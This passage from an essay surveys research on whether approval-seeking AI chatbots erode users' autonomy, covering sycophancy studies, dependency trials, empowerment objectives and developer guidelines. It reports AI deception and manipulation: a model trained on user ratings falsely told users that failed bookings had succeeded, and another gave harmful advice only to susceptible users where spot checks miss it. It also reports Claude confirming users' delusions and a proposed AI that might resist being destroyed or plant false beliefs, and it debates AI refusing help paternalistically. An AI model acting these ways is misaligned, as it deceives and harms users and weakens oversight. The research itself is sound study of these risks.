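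Refusing contentment would also harm people who are suffering now. *Against Longtermism* objects that a working paper by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves tells people to ignore the effects of their actions over the next hundred or even thousand years. Someone with severe depression has little reason to wait while philosophers work out what the best feasible future would be. It would be even crueler to leave her depressed because her complaints might help other people find their mistakes.

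But the argument from error correction doesn't require this. A patient who recovers from depression can stop taking her medicine, her doctors can compare her with other patients, and she can still be angry about politics. Recovery may even make her a better critic, since despair often stops people from acting on what is wrong. The argument applies to contentment that spreads to everyone, covers every part of life and can't be undone.

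MacAskill proposes that society aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which it could guide itself toward a near-best future. He prefers this to choosing one vision of the best future and heading straight for it. A contented society could be in viatopia if its people still wanted to know where they had gone wrong.

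## Do today's AI systems please people at the cost of their autonomy?

Researchers can check whether today's chatbots please people with things that they later regret or that do them no good. Companies train chatbots partly on approval. Paid raters, or users pressing a thumbs-up button, judge answers soon after reading them, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they approved of. This works well if people approve of what serves them, but otherwise it creates the incentive to change or flatter users that Carroll and colleagues described mathematically.

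### Handing over judgement in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, then summarised groups of similar ones for the researchers.

Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered if their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to Claude or losing a skill doesn't count in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered by this definition, so the definition leaves out much of Krook's worry about unused abilities. A conversation rarely reveals what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment,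 on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| What Claude might distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
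| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

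These frequencies are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The AI classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe distortions of beliefs are also so rare that if the classifier wrongly gave that label to just one harmless conversation in 2,000, about two thirds of the cases in the category would be false alarms.

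Users usually asked for the responses they received. Some had Claude write every message to a person they were dating, sent the messages unchanged and came back for the next one. Others described plots against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes people as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude goes along with it. This resembles the willing surrender Krook imagined, though it occurred in a small minority of conversations.

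The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. People seemed to like having Claude judge or act for them until they saw the results. Some who had sent messages Claude wrote for them later said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But part of this reversal follows from the method, because the classifier used regret as one sign that a distortion had happened. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they missed anyone who regretted a message later and never told Claude.

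People who adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving high ratings. They are the users most like Joan, who also would have given her AI a thumbs-up.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic says flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so flattery alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

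Two other studies examined conversations that fed delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how each side's support for a delusion affected the other's later messages. The chatbot's influence on the person remained detectable for nine messages, compared with four for the person's influence on the chatbot. Chat logs can't show which of these people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

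### Flattery and other people

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all from cases where the community had decided that the poster had. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

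In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people in the United States discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of the AI model GPT-4o. The AI defended what some of them had done and criticised the others. After eight rounds of conversation, those it had defended rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those it had criticised. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. They rated the quality of the AI's answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

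The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. Neither a warmer tone nor knowing that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made a significant difference to these effects. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

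The main weakness of the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* is its comparison. In the live conversations, the researchers told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. No one established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts either, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground.

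In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This makes it more likely that criticism explains part of the earlier result, although blaming someone is not the same as refusing to apologise.

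Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, while others had no AI. At the end, people with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which means a random person from the flattering AI group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral AI group about 56% of the time.

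One plausible explanation is that friends seem less satisfying when people can compare them with an AI that always sympathises. In the trial, people who used the neutral AI felt that other people understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points. With the flattering AI the gap was 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the participants did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble.

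Many people prefer a flattering AI when given a choice. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Someone who turns to a flattering AI for comfort after a bad day may be choosing well. It is more worrying when someone wants an honest opinion and mistakes flattery for one. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair". They were in much the same position as Joan with her newsletter.

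### Wanting an AI more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to have it again. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can crave something more as they enjoy it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a friendly AI could have a similar effect. The study asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

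The researchers controlled the AI's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait inside a model. They multiplied the vector by a strength, λ, and added the result to the model's internal activity while it wrote. When λ was 1, the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. When λ was −1, it was cold and formal, and when λ was 0, the vector had no effect. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths and one of two topics, their feelings or British politics.

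At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. But ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so by the twentieth session the gap was about 4 points. People never found the friendlier versions significantly more helpful.

Users of the friendly versions, however, became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. Their interest in future AI companionship also rose by nearly 6 points. Moderate friendliness (λ = 0.5) had the strongest effect, while the friendliest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as theirs at λ = 0.28.

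They then sorted participants by how each person's liking and wanting had changed, measuring wanting by sadness at the end of conversations.

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23% who wanted the AI more but liked it less. The table includes people who used the cold versions, so friendliness can't be responsible for all of these cases. Comparing the randomly assigned groups suggests that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one. The figure was one in 11 when the friendly AI also talked with people about their feelings and the cold one discussed politics.

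"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people may miss something even if they have grown slightly bored with it. Missing a chatbot isn't necessarily a loss of autonomy either, because the person may not mind missing it, unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wishes he didn't want the drug.

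After four weeks, the friendly versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. The estimates make an average benefit or harm larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. Conversations with the friendly AI slightly improved people's mood at the time, but this benefit faded. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations mostly did not affect how people felt about it.

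In an earlier trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could have caused either change.

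People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The regression coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5). This doesn't show that the extra use caused the harm, because someone whose partner left partway through the study might have become lonely and used ChatGPT more as a result.

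The randomised parts of Fang and colleagues' trial are better evidence, and they don't support the simple claim that warmer chatbots make people more dependent. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT in an emotionally engaging voice were less dependent on it than people who typed, by about 0.11 points, and slightly less lonely. This advantage faded among heavy users. The engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day instead of four, and the comparison leaves out any effect of that extra time because it adjusts for daily use.

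Chatbots can also please people by helping them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people reconsider painful beliefs about a breakup, and found a sustained reduction in distress. When asked whether they would recommend the session, users gave it an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 in a control group that only filled in a survey. Straight after the session, 62% of users said they had had a sudden insight, compared with 19% of the control group. A week later, users who responded were still more than twice as likely as the control group to report one. The ratings came only from people who completed the follow-up questions, but the session seems to have helped users as well as pleased them.

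That chatbot was built for a particular purpose, while Kirk and colleagues' AI was a general assistant that people talked to about their feelings. This may be why the chatbot helped and the assistant made no lasting difference, though the studies also differed in who took part and how unhappy participants were at the start.

### What training on approval can teach

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on user approval could teach it to deceive users. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so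 it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead.

In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some simulated users approved when it encouraged plans such as taking drugs, while the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. If all of that 2% received harmful advice, someone checking 30 random conversations would have a better than even chance of finding nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem too. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

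The experiment made this kind of targeting fairly easy to learn, because the researchers had another AI write descriptions suggesting that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent. It shows that a model trained on approval can learn to manipulate people, but not how often this happens when real people give the ratings.

In a milder case, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tested the update before its release had seemed to like it.

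Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a second AI that predicts which answers people would prefer. Companies often train such models and use their scores to improve a chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that a standard preference model scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering answers were. This model was trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The real users' ratings leaned toward disempowering conversations, so a company that trained directly on those ratings would run a greater risk of making its chatbot disempowering.

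None of these later findings involves a released chatbot that singles out susceptible users, as Williams and colleagues' model did. Such a chatbot would be difficult to find because it would behave normally with almost everyone who tested it.

### Years, societies and stronger systems

None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, so they can't show what happens over years. If the trends that Kirk and colleagues measured continued at the same rate, the friendly versions would stop being more engaging than the less friendly ones after about 12 more sessions. People might then use them less, or their growing attachment might keep them coming back.

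Slow changes in what people want would be even harder to detect. If an AI reduced Marek's love of making things from 8 out of 10 to 2 over ten years, his rating would fall by an average of only 0.05 points a month, far too little for a trial of this size and length to detect.

The trials can't measure effects on whole societies either, because they compare individuals who live in the same one. If widespread chatbot use made everyone a slightly worse listener, friendships would become less satisfying in every group, including among people without a chatbot. There might be no difference between the groups even though all of them were worse off. Studies that compared whole towns or schools could in principle detect such an effect.

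The results are also weak evidence about far more capable systems. The trials used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and similar models, which newer models have surpassed, and most of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A more capable system could give much better advice, and people who followed it might have fewer regrets. It could also be much better at working out what each person will approve of. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective unless the feedback improves.

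No chatbot in these studies could choose a person's friends or spend ten years steering her toward a new ambition. If one did, the methods Sharma and colleagues used might not detect it, because they depend largely on people expressing regret or acting on visibly false beliefs. Joan regrets nothing, and a transcript of her conversations would show a cheerful woman asking sensible questions about old letters.

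## How could an AI help people without taking over their lives?

Joan's AI could not have found out what was wrong by asking her if she was satisfied. Several researchers therefore want an AI to protect something besides people's approval, but they disagree about what.

### When a machine should refuse

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Stuart Russell said that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough to learn. The machines he proposes would have a single purpose, satisfying human preferences, which they would start out uncertain about and learn mainly from how people behave. Russell thinks people don't want, in the long run, to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own abilities, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes withhold help without needing a special rule to do so.

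Under Russell's principle, an AI would hold back only as far as people want to stay capable. A man who asks for help tying his shoelaces every morning gives the AI more evidence each day that he wants help. It would have to infer from something else, such as his remarks about his father's old age, that he would rather manage alone. If an AI taught people not to mind losing their abilities, the principle would give it no reason to refuse any request for help.

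Parents also refuse to tie a child's laces because the child will need the skill, but under deep redundancy nobody would need it. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly, he thinks, because they had to. He fears a future like E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and attend remote lectures. He thinks preventing this would take changes in culture and education as well as better machines. If one company's machine refused to tie the laces, that would achieve little if a rival's machine would do it.

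### Keeping options open

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that an AI built to serve people's intentions will tend to simplify those intentions, because simple ones are easier to serve. They want AI to protect agency as a separate goal. They define agency as having options, preferably many, that will stay available and lead to well-being.

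Their formula gives each of a person's goals a value, based on how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it, and adds up the values. A plain total would let a large gain in one goal make up for ruining the others, so they further reduce the value of any goal that an action has made worse. Suppose a woman has three goals worth 5 points each, for a total of 15. An AI could raise one to 12 and lower the other two to 2 each. The plain total would rise to 16, but halving the two lowered values gives 12 + 1 + 1, or 14. That is less than the original 15, so the AI should not make the change.

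The formula fails when a goal's score falls to zero. If the AI raised one goal's score to 16 and reduced the other two to zero, halving those zeros would change nothing, and the total of 16 would count as an improvement. Subtracting points for the size of each loss would fix this.

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding on average. Random outside influences pushed the value of each option up and down. Over 10,000 choices, the person chose all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it expected the person to value most and slightly raised that option's value. Each nudge was 1/200th the size of a random influence, but 10,000 nudges in the same direction would add up to 50 times the size of one. The person ended up choosing one option almost every time.

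This AI was truthful and knew exactly what the person valued. The person also received more reward than before, so the AI would have done well on a satisfaction survey. An AI that knew only the person's original values narrowed their choices more slowly. A hard limit on how far the AI could change any option's value largely preserved the person's choices, though Mitelut and colleagues admit this result is trivial. The simulation is too simple to predict how real recommender systems behave, and settling on a favourite isn't always a loss. But the simulation does show that an AI can narrow someone's wants without lying to them or having any aim of its own.

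### Counting the goals within reach

Mitelut's measure requires someone to judge which goals are good for a person. Research on "empowerment" tries to avoid that judgement by measuring how much people can bring about, whatever they happen to want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals. It considers every goal a person might have and estimates *C*, the chance that she would achieve it if she tried, with a small reduction for delay. It then squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

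power = log₂(sum of *C*²)

If she can be sure of achieving whichever of four goals she chooses, the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits. With eight such goals it is 3 bits, so each extra bit represents a doubling of the sum. Squaring the chances favours reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes give a sum of 2, or 1 bit. The coin tosses offer four possible outcomes, each of which she has a ½ chance of achieving if she picks the right toss, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is zero.

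Adding options can reduce a person's power on this measure, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If each wrong option on a menu is one tenth as likely to be picked as the one she wants, she has a 50% chance of picking the right one when there are ten wrong options.

| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.7 |
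| 9 | 56% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9% | −0.2 |

An AI that maximised her power would offer her nine options. If she never made mistakes, more options would always give her more power, but they might not make her life any better. Choosing among 64 brands of soap would give her 6 bits of power, three times as much as choosing among four careers. Designers could avoid this by counting all the soaps as one goal, but they would then have to judge which differences matter, which the measure was meant to avoid.

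Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to make binding promises so that people can plan around it, and to sometimes ask people to confirm an order in case it was a mistake. They expect it would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate and so achieve more.

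The basic objective gives the AI little reason to keep people from depending on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume that it might at any time start acting at random, or even against people's interests. It would then have a reason to make sure people could cope without it. This is a clever way to get something like Russell's restraint without asking whether people want to be independent.

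In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied a simpler version of empowerment to a programming assistant. They trained it to write code only as far as another AI model could easily predict what came next, then hand over to the programmer. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred it to a conventional assistant. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them more often and deleted less of what they had accepted.

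This is good evidence that an assistant can be more useful by doing less. But a predictable decision can still be important. A man may want to write his own wedding speech even if his friends know exactly what he will say. A model that predicted people better would also stop less often, so the same training could leave people with less to do as AI improved.

Helping one person can limit someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that increased its user's power reduced a bystander's power in 106 layouts of a small simulated world. Having it maximise their combined power instead helped the bystander in 52% of those layouts, but left the user with less reward.

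### Growth, inquiry and keeping the peace

Someone can have plenty of options and still live badly. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should support flourishing directly while remaining safe. It compares AI to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final decision to them. Because cultures and individuals understand flourishing differently, it proposes that users and communities choose what their systems aim at, and that many bodies oversee AI instead of one.

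Laukkonen and colleagues propose measuring whether an AI is a "scaffold" or a "crutch". An AI is a scaffold if a student who uses it to solve an equation can solve the next one alone, or can at least check the answer expertly. Studies lasting months or years could also follow people's skills, autonomy and resilience. This approach would be much better than asking people whether they liked the answers, but it would penalise some harmless help, such as translating a menu, since most people who ask for that don't want to learn the language.

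*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) warns that life is becoming so complicated that people may be unable to act effectively without AI, but that AI may choose their direction for them. Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, criticises nudges, which change how people choose without removing any options, such as enrolling staff in a pension unless they opt out. He thinks nudging by AI on a large scale could become a soft form of totalitarianism. He would prefer an AI that asks questions, as Socrates did, and helps people reach their own conclusions.

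If a woman asked such an AI whether to leave her job, it might ask what she would miss instead of recommending an answer. But questions can also steer people. If it asked only that, staying would look better. One test for steering would be to give the same AI to people with different values and see whether they still reached different conclusions. People also have too little time to think deeply about everything, as Koralus acknowledges, so they would need a way to ask for a plain answer.

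The Cosmos Institute, which trains people who build AI, describes the risk to autonomy as a matter of degree. In *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, it writes that technology can extend people's abilities, arrange their choices, imitate their judgement or act in their place. When an AI drafts three answers and a person picks one, the choice is still theirs, but they get less practice at working things out.

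*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence that would prevent invasions, large biological attacks and the building of dangerous rivals to itself. It would leave ordinary crime to governments and would not try to improve anyone's life. Like Yudkowsky's stable rules, it would not meddle in individual lives. The world's major powers would agree on its duties beforehand, and could change them or shut it down only if all of them agreed.

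The night watchman's job would still be broader than its name suggests, because it would also have to prevent anyone from permanently locking in bad values or governments. If a country voted to shape all its children so that they would always be content, the night watchman would have to decide whether that was a lock-in. People would also live under a power they could not easily remove, which Pettit would call domination. And as a commenter on the essay pointed out, people living in peace could still hand their decisions to other AI systems.

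The table shows what each proposal might have meant for Joan while she was still trying to compose. The last column is inferred from the proposals.

| Proposal | What the AI protects | Possible measure | What it might have done for Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Her preferences, including any wish to stay capable | What her behaviour reveals | Taught her, but left the composing to her |
| Mitelut and colleagues | The value of her future options | Losses in any goal | Refused to let her interest in music wither |
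| Heitzig and Potham | Her power to achieve many goals | Bits | Made both music and history easier to pursue |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Growth in a direction she chooses | What she can later do alone | Offered honest coaching if she wanted it |
| Koralus | Her own judgement | Whether people with different values still reach different conclusions | Asked what she hoped to get from composing |
| Night watchman | Peace | Wars and attacks prevented | Nothing |

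Only the night watchman would certainly have left her alone, and it isn't obvious that any of the others would have made her happier than her actual AI did.

### What developers promise and what their models do

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude tells the model to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as what they want now. It says reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide this while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Claude may influence people with evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

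The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also forbid its models from manipulating users or hiding relevant facts to pursue an agenda. If a request conflicts with a user's longer-term goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect the user's decision. *SIGMA* (2026), a research paper on training models from such documents, includes a sample principle that refusing because a person supposedly can't handle the answer is "both disrespectful and usually mistaken".

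These documents describe what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency and tested 25 models on them. An AI wrote 500 test messages for each kind, and another AI graded the replies. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for not steering users away from their own values.

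Some of the largest differences were between developers. When users asked a model to make an important decision for them, such as whether to leave a job, Anthropic's models scored 60% for leaving the decision to the user, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. But Anthropic's models scored lowest for respecting users' values, at 25%. Behaviour also changed between versions. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 90% for declining to become a user's partner or professional adviser, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%.

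All these models came out before the 2026 constitution, so the results can't show whether it works. Each test also contained only one message, and the scoring standards were debatable. To test respect for values, for instance, Sturgeon and colleagues invented users who cared more about something like palindromes than about money. A model lost points if it recommended the money, though many people would consider that good advice.

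The test of important decisions is even more awkward. The users said they wanted the model to decide and gave a reason, such as being under stress. To get full marks, a model had to refuse an adult's request in order to protect that adult's agency.

### Who decides when the AI should hold back?

An AI that withholds help for a person's own good is being paternalistic, even if that good is her independence. Russell's comparison to parents shows this, because parents have an authority over small children that they don't have over adults. A man with arthritis may have good reasons never to tie his own shoelaces again, and he shouldn't have to defend them to a machine. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated disempowering conversations highly, and they accept that this could reflect a real and lasting wish to defer.

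An AI that does everything people ask will change what they can do, so giving help is not neutral either. According to Koralus, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges in a similar way, arguing that people always choose in some setting, so someone may as well design it to benefit them. Koralus replies that a setting can exist without a designer, just as old cities have streets that nobody planned. An AI must have some default level of help, but its designers needn't choose that level to make people live as the designers think best.

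An AI could let each person choose how much it does for them. A student could ask for hints instead of answers, and a busy accountant could tell it to do everything. *Position* (2026), which argues for training AI to improve users' well-being, recommends settings of this kind. The AI would briefly explain its reasons whenever it pushed back, and users could always overrule it. This leaves adults to make their own decisions. In Sturgeon's tests of whether models encourage learning, the simulated students asked not to be told the answer, so a model that held back was doing what they wanted.

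But a setting is hard to stick to if one click turns it off. The student may switch to full answers at midnight before a deadline. She could choose to have changes take effect the next day, much as Pettit's drinker must give a day's notice to get his key back.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that a person whose judgement an AI has gradually taken over may be satisfied, so her consent is poor evidence that she is autonomous. The paper suggests examining how she decided, including whether she had real alternatives and could disagree. That is reasonable, but she would also need protection from examiners who decide that any contented user has lost her autonomy.

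*An AI could defer to what people would endorse on reflection.* Anthropic uses this test to judge whether relying on an AI is acceptable, which explains why having it translate a menu seems harmless but having it do all of a student's homework does not. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) similarly proposes that conversational AI should have a duty, like a trustee's, to serve its users' best interests even when these differ from what users ask for. It also says the AI should be an adviser, not a moral authority.

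People usually haven't thought through whether they would want an AI to refuse them help, so the AI has to predict what they would conclude. Suppose it refuses only when it predicts that the person would approve on reflection, and it is right nine times out of ten. Of every 100 adults it refuses, ten would still object after thinking it over. Those ten lose a few seconds if they can overrule the AI, but if they can't, it has overruled them because of opinions they don't hold. A prediction about reflection is therefore a good reason for a warning or a question, but a weak reason for a final refusal.

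This test fails once an AI has changed what people want, as does the endorsement condition in *Constructive Alignment*. It would therefore have protected Joan only if the AI had asked her ten years ago.

*Communities could choose publicly.* A student who is the only one to give up AI help may fall behind, just as a company that went back to human decisions would. A school could set one rule for everyone, and parents and students could argue about it openly. Laukkonen and colleagues favour this kind of local control.

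Communities can be paternalistic too, and the people they overrule may find it harder to leave town than to switch apps. Vasanti's neighbours might have chosen an AI that advised women to put up with violent husbands. If an AI had already made a town's residents content, they might vote to change nothing. Public choice therefore suits shared institutions, such as schools and archives, better than it suits private advice, and it works only if people know what the AI is doing.
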